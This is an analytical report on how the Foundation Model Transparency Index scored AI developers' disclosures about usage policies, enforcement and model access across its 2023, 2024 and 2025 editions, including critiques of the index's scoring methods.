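# Usage policies and model access in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023–2025

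## How the index awards points, and which subjects score highest

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI, or "the index") scores AI developers on what they disclose about themselves and their models. A foundation model, such as GPT-4, Claude or Llama, is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) lead the project, with colleagues at Princeton, MIT and, in the latest edition, Berkeley. They published editions in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), listed no newer edition as of July 2026.

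The idea of an index comes from the social sciences, where indexes combine many measurements into one number. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) cite the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries, and a ranking of technology companies by the group Ranking Digital Rights. They feared that AI companies would be as secretive as social media companies had been, and wanted a record of what each company disclosed.

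The Stanford center has partnerships with some of the companies in the index, including Google and IBM, and IBM came first in 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) disclose these partnerships in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and say the partnerships did not affect the scoring.

### How a score is made

Each edition has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, grouped into three domains. The upstream domain covers what goes into the model, such as data, labor and computing power ("compute"). The model domain covers the model's properties, abilities and risks, and who can get access to it. The downstream domain covers what happens after release, including the developer's usage policy, its published rules on who may use the model and for what. Each domain is divided into subdomains, such as Model Access.

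Every question counts equally, so a subject's share of the total score is proportional to its number of questions. For each of the first two editions, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024), an early version of that year's paper, lists ten questions on data, seven each on compute and impact, five on usage policy, and three on model access. When a subject has few questions, a single answer can change its average noticeably. The 2023 figure for model access rests on 30 answers, three for each of ten companies, so changing one answer moves it by more than three percentage points.

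The team judges each company on one flagship model. Two researchers independently score every question 0 or 1, then discuss the scores on which they differ. They agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 scores in 2023 and 89.4% of 1,300 in 2025. Because there are no half points, an answer that falls just short of the criterion gets 0, the same as no answer, and any answer that meets it gets 1, however thorough it is.

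The company can then reply. In 2023, eight of the ten companies contested some scores, and their totals rose by only 1.25 points on average. Replies had a larger effect in 2025, when companies corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 questions and scores rose by 9.71 points between the first draft and the final version. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's effort considerably affects its score, so a high total partly reflects the staff time spent.

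### A point rewards disclosure

Developers earn points for publishing their practices clearly enough, whether or not those practices are good. A developer with lax rules for its users can therefore earn the same point as one with strict rules.

Under the standard that Bommasani and colleagues set in 2023, a company that openly says it takes no action on some matter generally gets the point for that matter. Such statements were exceedingly rare in the first edition but became more common once companies began to write their own reports, and they can raise an average substantially. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average score on data labor (the people who write or label training material) rose from 17% to 50%, in large part because more companies said they used no outside data labor. The average among the 11 companies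 that did not say this was 36%.

OpenAI's total rose from 48 to 49 in 2024 because of one new disclosure about detecting machine-generated content, even though it had no working tool to report. OpenAI explained that it had withdrawn its detector for inaccuracy, which implied that it could not recognize text from GPT-4.

The 2025 edition extended the rule further by letting a developer earn a point for saying that it lacks the information and naming the party that holds it. This matters most for companies that sell to other businesses and do not see how those customers use their models. Writer, one such company, scored 100% on usage data, although no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Writer and IBM said that the firms deploying their models do not share that information with them.

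Only a few of the 100 questions in the 2025 edition depend on a developer's conduct. Wan and colleagues list six that a developer can satisfy only by making something public, such as a change log or the model's weights (the trained parameters that make the model run).

### Three editions, three ways of gathering evidence

In 2023 the team scored ten developers using only information that was already public, which it found through a fixed search procedure. The average score was 37 out of 100. Meta came first with 54 and Amazon last with 12.

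For 2024 the researchers kept the 100 questions but changed the source of the answers, asking 19 developers to submit transparency reports that answer each question in turn. Fourteen agreed. The average score rose to 58. Much of the rise came from the new procedure, because companies released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions, which was worth 14.2 points. Without those points the average would have been about 44.

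The 2025 edition mixed the two methods because fewer companies cooperated. The team approached 23 companies, and seven sent reports. The researchers wrote reports for six more (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) by searching public material with the help of an AI agent. The average score for all 13 companies was 40.69, which the website rounds to 41 and the paper's abstract gives as 40.

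The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Part of that gap comes from the method, since a company can add facts that no outsider could find, but part of it probably reflects a real difference in transparency. On the six questions that depend on something publicly visible, where it should hardly matter who wrote the report, the first group still averaged 4.6 points and the second 3.5.

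Some company scores in the running text of the 2025 paper are wrong. One passage gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, while other passages give 46 and 31. The higher figures are correct, because they bring the sum of the 13 company scores to 529, which matches the published average of 40.69.

### Which subjects score highest

The table gives the average share of available points in five subjects.

| Subject | 2023 (10 developers) | 2024 (14 developers) | 2025 (13 developers) |
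|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | 44% | 57% | 69% |
| Model access | 57% | 79% (eight returning developers only) | 40% |
| Data | 20% | 34% | Acquisition 31%, properties 15% |
| Compute | 17% | 51% | 26% |
| Impact | 11% | 15% | Impact 29%, usage data 25% |
| All 100 questions | 37% | 58% | 41% |

The 2024 entry for model access is calculated by taking the 2023 scores of the eight developers scored in both years and adding the changes that Bommasani and colleagues list for them.

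Usage policy was a middling subject in 2023, with an average score seven points above the overall average but below those for model access, the basic properties of models, and capabilities. In 2024 its published average was one point below the overall average and far below the highest-scoring subjects, which were user interface (chiefly whether people learn that they are dealing with an AI) at 93%, and capabilities and model basics at 89% each. Usage policy scored near the top only in 2025, when its average was 28 points above the overall average.

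Even then, usage policy averaged 69%, behind downstream mitigations at 75%. Downstream mitigations are the safeguards and guidance that a developer offers to those who build on its model. Release, which includes terms of use and change logs, also averaged 69%, and the rules for the model's own behavior averaged 67%.

Model access, by contrast, scored 20 points above the overall average in 2023 and was strong again in 2024 among the eight developers with comparable figures, but fell to average in 2025. Data and impact scored well below the overall average in all three editions. Compute also scored well below it in 2023 and 2025, but came within seven points of it in 2024.

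The 57% for usage policy in 2024 is somewhat suspect. The same calculation that gives 79% for model access gives the eight returning developers about 83% on usage policy. For all 14 developers to average 57%, the six newcomers would have had to average roughly 23%, although their overall scores were only a point lower than those of the other eight. The newcomers may have disclosed that little about their usage policies, or one of the published figures may be wrong.

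AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in every edition, so their scores give a steadier comparison over time. Their average on usage policy, calculated like the model access average from the published subdomain scores, rose from 47% in 2023 to 83% in 2024, then fell to 73% in 2025. Their model access average went from 50% to 72% to 42%, and their overall average from 36 to 54 to 43. The six therefore scored above their overall average on usage policy in all three editions, and on model access in the first two. Their usage policy average fell between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that the apparent rise across all companies was largely due to the change in which companies were included.

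In 2025, the usage policy average depended less on the top-scoring companies than most other averages did. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs scored 95, 72 and 66 overall, far ahead of everyone else. Without them, the average falls from 31% to 15% on data acquisition, from 26% to 11% on compute, from 29% to 13% on impact and from 40% to about 33% on model access, but only from 69% to 66% on usage policy. Even companies that disclose almost nothing else publish rules for their users, and no company scored below 40% on usage policy.

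### What changed in the questions

Any comparison with 2025 is also difficult because Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the index that year. Of the 100 questions, 55 are new, 36 are reworked, and nine are unchanged. Differences between 2024 and 2025 scores therefore reflect both new behavior and new questions, and the subdomain averages don't show how much each contributed.

The researchers deliberately made some questions stricter. The old question on capabilities gave a point for any clear description of several things the model can do, so developers could earn it with phrases as vague as "text generation". The new one requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically worked on in the last stages of training. The researchers made other questions easier to answer, for example by requiring only the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

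The five subjects in the table changed by different amounts. The 2025 edition replaced two of the five usage policy questions but kept their focus. The model access group grew from three questions to four and now requires more specific information. Data was split into several subdomains. Only one of the seven impact questions in 2025 comes from the earlier editions, which counted it under distribution. The new impact questions are mostly about products and types of customer, while the old ones covered matters such as affected people and market sectors. The rise in the impact score from 15% to 29% is therefore poor evidence that developers have become more open about their effects on the world, especially since ten of the 13 companies averaged only 13%.

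Still, some of the decline came from companies no longer disclosing information they had disclosed before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), but gave no figure for its next flagship model.

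## What developers disclose about usage policies and enforcement

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy (AUP), typically sets a minimum age and bans uses such as fraud, malware and harassment. Every edition of the index has included five questions about these policies and their enforcement (how a developer detects and responds to breaches).

In 2023 and 2024 the five questions were whether the developer:

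- describes who can and cannot use the model
- describes which uses it permits, restricts and prohibits
- discloses how it enforces the policy
- gives users a justification when it acts against them
- discloses a way to appeal

For 2025, Wan and colleagues kept the first three questions and replaced the last two with one on enforcement statistics and one on regional differences. They drew on the example of social media platforms such as Meta's, which regularly publish figures on how they enforce their rules.

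The 2025 questions moved the focus away from individual users, who want to know why they lost an account and how to contest the decision. Researchers and regulators are more interested in how often users lose accounts. A developer now loses no points for offering neither an explanation nor an appeal.

### The scoring rules in 2025

For each question, the transparency reports give the scoring rule, the company's answer, and a sample answer that would earn the point. The table paraphrases the rules from Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. A distribution channel is a way people reach the model, such as the developer's own app or a cloud service.

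| Question | What earns the point | What also earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and prohibited users | A description of the policy on users for the top five distribution channels | A general policy that the developer confirms applies to those channels, or having no restrictions on users |
| Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | A rough description of at least two of these three categories for the top five channels | The same alternatives as for users |
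| Enforcement process | The automated or manual processes for detecting, reviewing and responding to possible violations | A statement that the developer uses no such methods |
| Enforcement frequency | Statistics such as counts of violations or actions taken | A statement that the developer does not enforce its policy |
| Regional variations | The differences in its usage policy or its rules for model behavior, with examples from multiple specific regions | A statement that no differences exist |

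Only the rule on the enforcement process specifies what counts as insufficient disclosure. The developer must make a reasonable effort to provide most of the information, and a single line reserving the right to terminate accounts is not enough.

### Who scored best

OpenAI led in 2023 with four of the five points. In 2024, the six companies that appear in every edition together earned 25 of 30 possible points, so at least one must have earned all five.

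Some of the 2024 gains came from information that companies had not published before. According to Wan and colleagues, this information was concentrated in usage policies, data labor and compute. Multiple companies clarified how their usage policies work and how they enforce them. The 2024 reports label new information of this kind. For example, Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) includes a note that the company disclosed the size of its training data as part of the index.

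In 2025, only Anthropic scored all five points. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM and Writer scored four each. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored three each, and Meta scored two.

That makes 45 points out of a possible 65. Of these, 26 are for describing permitted users and permitted uses, which all 13 companies did. Only two other questions in the index, those on terms of use and change logs, earned points for every company. Wan and colleagues observe that disclosure is high where it matches what regulators expect and what companies normally publish when they release a product.

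Developers earned 19 of 39 points (49%) on the other three questions. The 69% average for usage policy therefore combines a perfect score for disclosing the rules with a score of about half for enforcement and regional differences. The 49% is still above the index's overall average of 41%, but much of it comes from the question on regions, which requires little.

The reports for five of the companies show where the points came from:

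| Company | Enforcement process | Enforcement frequency | Regional variations | Total, including the two questions everyone met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Google | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| IBM | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Number that met it | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | |

These five companies earned ten of the 19 points. Of the other eight, Amazon and Writer earned two each; Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned one each; and Meta earned none.

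Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high overall as those whose reports the index team wrote, but on usage policy the two groups averaged 71% and 67%. Companies have to show their usage policies to users, so outsiders can find them easily and a company gains less by writing its own report.

Developers that release their model's weights outscored the others overall and in each of the three domains, but on usage policy they averaged 64%, against 73% for developers that keep their weights closed. One likely reason is that a developer can do little to police a model that people run on their own computers. It can still earn both enforcement points by saying that it does not enforce its policy. Meta, whose Llama 4 has open weights, earned neither point.

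### What the rules cover

Companies earned the same points for quite different rules. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, or older where local law sets a higher minimum. OpenAI accepts users aged 13 and over, requires a parent's permission for those under 18, and excludes embargoed countries and sanctioned entities, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. Google requires developers who build on Gemini to be at least 18, but lets younger people use a Google account with a parent's permission.

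IBM's rules depend on where people get the model. Customers of watsonx.ai, IBM's own platform, must follow its usage policy, which forbids mass surveillance, racial profiling and fully automated decisions that put life, property or legal rights at risk. As IBM explains in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, anyone can also download its Granite models under the Apache 2.0 license, which does not restrict how people use them. Some other outlets apply their own terms.

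The answers also vary a lot in detail. AI21 Labs listed examples of permitted, restricted and prohibited uses, and its prohibited list includes giving any medical or financial advice. Google answered with one sentence pointing to its Prohibited Use Policy. OpenAI gave the same answer to the questions about uses and users, mostly about age limits and trade sanctions. The scorers accepted it for the question about uses because OpenAI's usage policy itself covers them.

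Four of the five companies earned the point for regional differences by saying that their policy is the same everywhere. Anthropic initially argued that it should not have to state this, since readers would assume it. IBM, the exception, cited only one region, through a clause saying that its cloud service is not intended for uses that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk. The scoring rule asks for examples from multiple regions, so the scorers seem to have been lenient.

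Restrictions can also differ between customers, which a question about regions doesn't cover. In its usage policy, Anthropic reserves the right to agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges that the contract and its safeguards adequately limit the potential harm. Those exceptions could matter more than any difference between countries, but none of the five questions is about them.

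### How companies describe enforcement

Of the five companies, Google gave the fullest account of its enforcement process. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company describes these steps for customers of its cloud service:

1. Automated classifiers look for possible violations.
2. If they find suspicious activity that needs investigation, Google may log the customer's prompts. It stores them for up to 30 days and does not train models on them.
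3. Authorized employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer for an explanation.
4. Google may suspend or end access if the customer does not fix the problem, or if the abuse is severe or repeated.

Google Cloud's customer documentation, *Abuse monitoring*, describes the same steps.

Anthropic's answer is less detailed, despite its perfect score. The company said its Trust and Safety team uses detection and monitoring, and that it may slow, suspend or terminate the access of users who break the rules. It also linked to a support page on user safety. In the quoted passage, the company does not explain what it monitors for, whether a person reviews each case, or how it chooses between penalties.

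IBM earned the point with one sentence naming two enforcement methods, self-reporting of high-risk activity and suspension after one or more violations. Elsewhere in its report, IBM says it does not monitor or log what watsonx.ai customers type into its models or what the models produce. That is good for customers' privacy, but it suggests IBM depends heavily on customers to report themselves. The scorers noted only that IBM had given "some description of enforcement".

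AI21 Labs provides the weakest evidence. Its entire answer in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* is that it combines automated checks with human review for severe or repeated violations, and issues warnings or suspensions after repeat violations. This repeats word for word the sample answer that the index team supplied with the question, and the scorers awarded the point. The answer may well be accurate, since many companies work this way, but a reader cannot tell whether AI21 Labs was describing its own process or only copied the sample.

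OpenAI did not receive the point, although it had previously published one of the more detailed accounts of enforcement. For the 2024 edition, it relied on the GPT-4 system card, which describes the model's risks and safeguards. According to the card, OpenAI used human reviewers and automated systems, including machine-learning classifiers, to find content that might break its rules. It could warn, temporarily suspend or, in severe cases, ban users who repeatedly broke them. Reviewers checked that the classifiers were blocking the right material, and the company investigated unusual traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse.

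For o3, its flagship model in the 2025 edition, OpenAI offered a single line from the system card, which said that the model can refuse to use the image generation tool when a prompt may violate OpenAI's policies. This line describes one safeguard in one tool and does not explain what happens to a user's account. The scorers called it "no substantive response", and Wan and colleagues present the change as an example of a company disclosing less than before.

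OpenAI did disclose less about enforcement than before, but the score somewhat exaggerates the decline. OpenAI's answer to another question in the same 2025 report, on defenses against attacks, described filtering requests and responses, monitoring for high-risk patterns such as hacking attempts, and taking action against accounts. This covers how the company detects violations and part of how it acts on them, but not the role of human reviewers or the sequence of warnings, suspensions and bans. OpenAI might have earned the point by repeating this material in its answer on enforcement. Even with that material, the report explains less about how the company polices o3 than the GPT-4 system card did about GPT-4.

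### How often companies act

Very few companies say how often they enforce their rules. On its website's transparency pages, Anthropic reported 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals. That is about one appeal for every 20 bans. Anthropic reversed about 3% of the appealed bans, or roughly one in 690 of all bans.

These figures show outsiders the scale of enforcement, which they could not learn from a policy document. They also show that banned users can appeal and sometimes win, which matters because the index no longer covers appeals. Anthropic could have earned the point by disclosing only the number of bans.

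The figures recorded in the index have no dates, so a reader cannot work out a monthly rate or tell whether bans are rising. They do not separate types of violation, such as spam and attempts to build weapons, and they count accounts rather than people, who may each have several. The low rate of reversals could mean that most bans were correct, or that Anthropic is reluctant to overturn its decisions. Deciding between these explanations would require a breakdown by type of violation and, ideally, an outside check on a sample of cases.

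The index team's sample answer describes a quarterly report that counts violations by category of prohibited use and lists the actions taken. But the written rule requires only statistics, and Anthropic's three numbers meet it.

OpenAI did not answer this question. IBM said it does not publish enforcement statistics. AI21 Labs said it discusses concerns directly with the developers who use its models and does not publish violations. None of the three earned the point, because declining to publish statistics is different from saying there is no enforcement to report.

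Google sought the point by citing reports it already publishes under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires many online services to report on how they moderate content. The reports cover services that the law classes as online platforms, hosting services or intermediary services. The scorers rejected them because they contain no details of enforcement on Gemini. Google also cited its figures on government requests to remove content, which include an entry for Bard, Gemini's former name. The scorers rejected these too, because a government's removal request is not a case of Google enforcing its own usage policy.

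A company can therefore report extensively on moderation and still publish nothing about its AI model. Meta is another such company. It did not earn the point for Llama 4, although Wan and colleagues cite its social media enforcement reports as a good example of this kind of disclosure.

Some information about enforcement also counts toward a separate question, in the index's group on monitoring after release, about whether a developer has a policy for reporting misuse of its model. To earn the point, a developer must explain how people can report an incident, how quickly it will respond, and when it will publish the results. Anthropic had published a report in March 2025 on malicious uses of Claude that it had detected and countered, but it scored 0 because the scorers found no policy on when it makes such reports public. IBM scored 1 for a written policy under which it aims to respond to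 critical incidents within 48 hours and "may" disclose them.

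## What developers disclose about access to their models

Access covers whether outsiders can use a model, on what terms, and how much of its internals they can inspect. Researchers who want to test a model for bias or dangerous abilities depend on the access its developer gives them.

Unlike most of the index, some of the access questions require a developer to open up its model in some way.

### The three questions of 2023 and 2024

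Bommasani and colleagues wrote three access questions for the first edition and kept them for the second.

| Question | What earned the point | Developers that met it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Access protocol | Saying where outsiders can apply for access, how the developer selects them, and by when it will decide | 5 of 10 |
| Black-box access | Any reasonable way for outsiders to send the model inputs and receive its outputs | 9 of 10 |
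| Full access | Releasing the model's weights | 3 of 10 |

A developer could earn the point for black-box access just by selling its model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. It could limit the number of requests or the kinds of customer, as long as it stated the limits. Releasing the weights also counted, since anyone who has them can run the model. Only Inflection missed this point in 2023, apparently because it offered a chatbot, Pi, but had not yet opened its API.

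Developers earned nine of their 17 access points that year on this question. They earned the other eight on the remaining two questions, out of a possible 20 (40%).

Developers had to do more to earn the point for an access protocol. OpenAI earned it in 2023 with a program for researchers that had an application form, published criteria and an expected reply within four to six weeks. Several other developers with closed weights also had application forms, but often did not explain how they would assess them. The text of the 2023 paper lists four developers that earned the point and leaves out Cohere, but the paper's table of scores includes Cohere, and the total of 17 points is correct only if Cohere's point counts.

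In 2023, Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI each earned all three points and were the only developers that released their weights. Cohere and OpenAI had two points each. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google had one each, and Inflection had none.

In 2024, AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google each gained a point for model access. All four still kept their weights closed and already had the black-box point, so the new point must have been for the access protocol. By then all eight returning developers had both points, and Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI differed from the rest only in releasing their weights. Across all 14 developers, Bommasani and colleagues found that open developers led by the widest margins on model access, data and data labor.

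### The four questions of 2025

For 2025, Wan and colleagues dropped the black-box question and kept the one on weights. They narrowed the question on access protocols to free API credits for researchers and added questions on specialized access and agent protocols. Agent protocols are standards that connect AI agents (models that carry out tasks using other software) to tools and to each other. Two examples are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol.

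| Question | What earns the point | Who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher credits | Saying where to apply, what the selection criteria are, and by when the developer will decide; or stating that it gives no credits | Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Writer (5) |
| Specialized access | Saying whether anyone gets early, subsidized or deeper access, and how many users in academia, industry, non-profits and government have it | Amazon, IBM (2) |
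| Open weights | Releasing the weights to the public at no cost; some restrictions on who may have them are allowed if the developer discloses them | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta (5) |
| Agent protocols | Listing each supported protocol and describing any deviations or proprietary extensions | Everyone except Meta, Midjourney, OpenAI and xAI (9) |

The 13 companies earned 21 of the 52 available points on these four questions, an average of 40%. IBM alone earned all four points, while OpenAI, Midjourney and xAI earned none. Mistral earned one, and the other eight companies earned two each, though not all on the same questions.

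The question on agent protocols accounted for nine of the 21 points. Without it, the average would have been 31%. Wan and colleagues included the question because shared protocols help agents from different developers work together, which concerns compatibility more than access. The question is also easy to answer for a company that wants other firms to build on its model, since those firms need to know what the model can connect to.

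Companies gave very different amounts of detail about their support for protocols such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Alibaba has a public code repository with guides to using MCP, under a license that lets anyone reuse the code. Some other companies only named the protocols they support. Anthropic earned its point with a passage in a product announcement saying that developers can connect Claude to external systems through MCP.

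### Two programs for researchers

The question on credits is stricter. The reports on Anthropic and OpenAI show that both companies give researchers free credits, but only Anthropic earned the point.

Stanford CRFM's report on Anthropic quotes a help page that links to an application form. According to the page, the program is meant for researchers working on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), and Anthropic evaluates applications on the first Monday of each month. The scorers accepted this as meeting all three requirements.

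OpenAI described two programs in Stanford CRFM's report on the company. One gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits, which last 12 months. The other gives open-source software projects up to $25,000 each from a $1 million pool. The scorers gave OpenAI no point because it had not disclosed its selection criteria or its policy on timing.

The complaint about timing seems harsh, since OpenAI said it reviews researchers' applications every three months, which is about as informative as Anthropic's first Monday of the month. But OpenAI's answer states how much money is available and not who qualifies for it, and that omission is enough to lose the point. OpenAI met a similar requirement in 2023, when its researcher program had published criteria. It may still publish them somewhere, but it did not include them in its 2025 answer.

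### Anthropic's objection to counting users

Only two companies earned the point for specialized access, though Anthropic came fairly close. It said that it had given early access to Claude 4 to the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, and to no other government partners. It also said that some customers get early access, but that it could not provide exact statistics on them.

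The scorers gave Anthropic 0 because of the missing numbers. Anthropic objected that the number of customers with early access would not clearly show how responsibly the company was acting.

To meet the criterion, a developer must disclose whether it provides specialized access and how many users have it in each of four groups (academia, industry, non-profits and government). The numbers only need to be accurate to one significant figure, so a company with 130 early customers could report 100. In the sample answer, a developer gives early access to 250 academics, two government bodies, and nobody in industry or at non-profits.

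Anthropic is right that a count of customers does not measure responsibility, since a company could be careless in giving early access to many customers or to very few. But the index does not treat a high number as better than a low one. Outsiders could also use the numbers to see whether the people trying a model before its release are mostly paying customers or mostly independent testers. They cannot tell this from Anthropic's answer.

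The answer also left out at least one outside tester, Apollo Research, which a count covering all four groups should have included. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic says it hired Apollo, an organization that tests AI models, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4 for signs of sabotage.

OpenAI lost the point for a similar reason. It named the same two government institutes, and its supporting evidence listed three other testers of o3, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The scorers counted only two organizations and said it was unclear whether these were all that had received specialized access. OpenAI would have lost the point even if they had counted all five, because it had not said that the list was complete.

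### How much of the fall comes from the questions

Model access averaged 79% among the eight returning developers in 2024, and 40% among all 13 companies in 2025. One way to estimate the effect of the new questions is to apply the three old ones to the 2025 companies:

- **Black-box access:** all 13 would probably have earned this point, since Wan and colleagues list every flagship model as available through an API or as open weights.
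- **Full access:** the five companies that released their weights would have earned it.
- **Access protocol:** at least the five companies that met the question on credits would have earned it, because the requirements are nearly the same. At most, all 13 would have.

That gives 23 to 31 points out of 39, or 59% to 79%. The new questions therefore account for at least 19 points of the 39-point fall, and possibly all of it.

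The average score of the six developers that appear in every edition fell from 72% to 42%. They would have averaged between 61% and 78% in 2025 on the old questions, so the new questions account for at least 19 points of the 30-point fall, and possibly all of it.

The range is wide because nobody scored the 2025 companies on the old access protocol question. Some of the drop from 79% to 40% may well be real. OpenAI is the most likely case, since it earned the protocol point in both earlier editions but did not state its criteria in 2025. But the drop is not good evidence that developers in general became more secretive about access, let alone that they restricted it.

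### Open weights and transparency

Releasing a model's weights gives outsiders the deepest access that the index measures. They can run the model on their own machines, modify it and study how it works without asking the developer. Wan and colleagues distinguish this kind of openness from transparency, which they define as public access to information.

Open weights and transparency often go together. In 2025, the five developers with open weights averaged 50 points out of 100 on the whole index, and the eight with closed weights averaged 35. But a few high scorers account for that gap. Among the open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 81 points, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which Wan and colleagues consider arguably the most prominent open developers, averaged only 30. (The paper also gives 25.3 for these three in one passage, but 30 fits the company scores.) Without Writer,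 which is one of the index's top three scorers along with IBM and AI21 Labs, the closed developers also averaged 30.

Information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, tends to come with open weights, partly because a model's size is hard to hide once people have downloaded it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which released open weights, each earned three of the four points for this information. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned none.

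Someone who downloads the weights of a model such as DeepSeek-R1 can test its answers thoroughly but learns much less about what data the developer trained it on, how the developer built it, or who uses it. Alibaba and DeepSeek each scored 17% for disclosing how they acquired their training data, and Meta scored 33%. All three scored zero on usage data. IBM was the only developer in the index to release code for training and running its model.

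Open developers had released more at the time of the first edition, in 2023. Two of the three, Hugging Face and Stability AI, had released their training data as well as their weights. The three together scored 53% on the upstream domain, compared with 9% for the closed developers.

### Mistral's change of release

A company's score on weights depends on which model the index team assesses. In 2024, Mistral submitted a report on Mistral 7B, which had open weights. Mistral didn't submit a report in 2025, so the team chose Mistral Medium 3, which customers can use only through an API. Mistral therefore lost the point for open weights, and the only point it scored for model access that year was for agent protocols.

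Mistral's total fell by 37 points, to 18. Only one of those points was for the weights question itself, but keeping the model closed probably made Mistral lose others, such as the points for describing the model's size and architecture. The stricter questions and the lack of a company report probably lowered the total too. Wan and colleagues note that several companies release other models on different terms from their flagships, so the lost point does not mean that Mistral stopped releasing weights altogether.

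AI21 Labs and IBM switched in the opposite direction, from closed flagship models in 2024 to open ones in 2025. Among the nine companies that the index scored in both years, the number with open flagships rose from two to three. The lower average for model access in 2025 therefore did not result from companies closing their weights.

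## Whether these disclosures are cheap to make

A company that offers a model to the public usually writes rules for its users whether or not anyone scores them. Publishing the rules takes little extra work, gives competitors nothing they can use, and may help the company in court if a user causes harm. Publishing details of the training data is riskier, because copyright holders could use them to sue and rivals could use them to build a similar model. If this is right, a high score on usage policy is weak evidence of how open a developer is willing to be.

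### Where the criticism comes from

EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, published a critique in October 2023, the same month as the index's first edition, objecting that the index overemphasizes "things that are easy for companies to address on paper without making real change". A company could raise its score by assigning staff to write documents, whatever its practices. Lambert (2023), one of the critique's four authors, added in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the index defines transparency "in a way that suits technology companies".

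EleutherAI was criticizing the whole index. Its separate objection to the usage policy questions was that they make no sense for a research model whose license already states what people may do with it. The critics also had a stake in the matter, because they or their institutions had worked on BLOOM-Z, a model the index scored in 2023.

The index's own team makes the legal and commercial parts of the argument. Wan and colleagues found that disclosure is high on "basic user-facing and legally-obligated subjects". They note that publishing terms of use helps a developer defend itself in court, while copyright suits discourage it from describing its training data. They offer this to explain the scores, and do not conclude that the usage policy points are worth less. Their point about courts concerns terms of use, which the index scores separately, but a usage policy normally binds users through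 those terms.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later academic critique, cites earlier work arguing that disclosure rules for AI may be inexpensive to adopt and still fail to protect consumers. It also says it is unclear what each of the index's data questions is meant to achieve, such as protecting copyright or privacy. Two of its authors, Klyman and Bommasani, work on the index. The critique suggests that disclosures about data can also have little practical value.

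### What data and impact points require

A developer can earn the point for permitted uses with a rough description of two categories of use. Many data and impact questions require names or numbers, including:

- the five largest sources of licensed data, and how the developer pays them
- the pay of the people who write or label training data, the countries where at least a quarter of them work, and how the developer protects them
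- every language that makes up at least 1% of the training text, with its share
- the five largest government contracts for the model
- the top five businesses that use the model
- the number of monthly users of each of the developer's top five products

These answers could hurt a company's business. A competitor could approach the customers it names, and a publisher could check whether a rival publisher got a better price. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals by other developers.

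But some of the points for data are easy to earn. Anthropic earned three of the 12 points for data acquisition by listing the ways it gathers data, naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it, and describing how it tells users that their chats may be used in training. Website owners use the name to block the crawler, so Anthropic had good reason to publish it anyway. Similarly, nine of the 13 companies named their compute provider, and seven of those simply said that they use their own machines.

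A developer can also earn points on some of the harder questions without disclosing the information requested. It gets the point on payments for licensed data if it says its contracts forbid disclosure, and the point on data workers if it says it does not know their conditions. The scorers gave Anthropic no point on payments because it cited its own commercial interests rather than a contract.

One usage policy disclosure, enforcement statistics, is also hard to make. A developer must keep consistent records of its actions and reveal to the public how much abuse it finds. Few developers publish these statistics. The difficulty of a disclosure therefore depends more on whether it requires specific facts or a general description than on whether it concerns usage policy or data.

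### The reasons companies give for refusing

On 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic said that the information is proprietary and that withholding it protects the company's competitive advantages and intellectual property. On licensed data, it added that naming the sources would not necessarily make development more responsible.

Amazon acknowledged that it does not publish the information for 33 questions, and Google did so for 30. Google sometimes gave more specific reasons:

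| Subject | Google's reason |
|---|---|
| Training data and how Google acquires it | Disclosure could help attackers "poison" the data by planting harmful material in it |
| Compute and model architecture | Disclosure could reveal trade secrets and help others reverse-engineer the model |
| Environmental impact | The industry has no standard way to report it |
| Total cost of the model | The figure is highly confidential |
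| Some distribution channels and effects on society | They are hard to measure |

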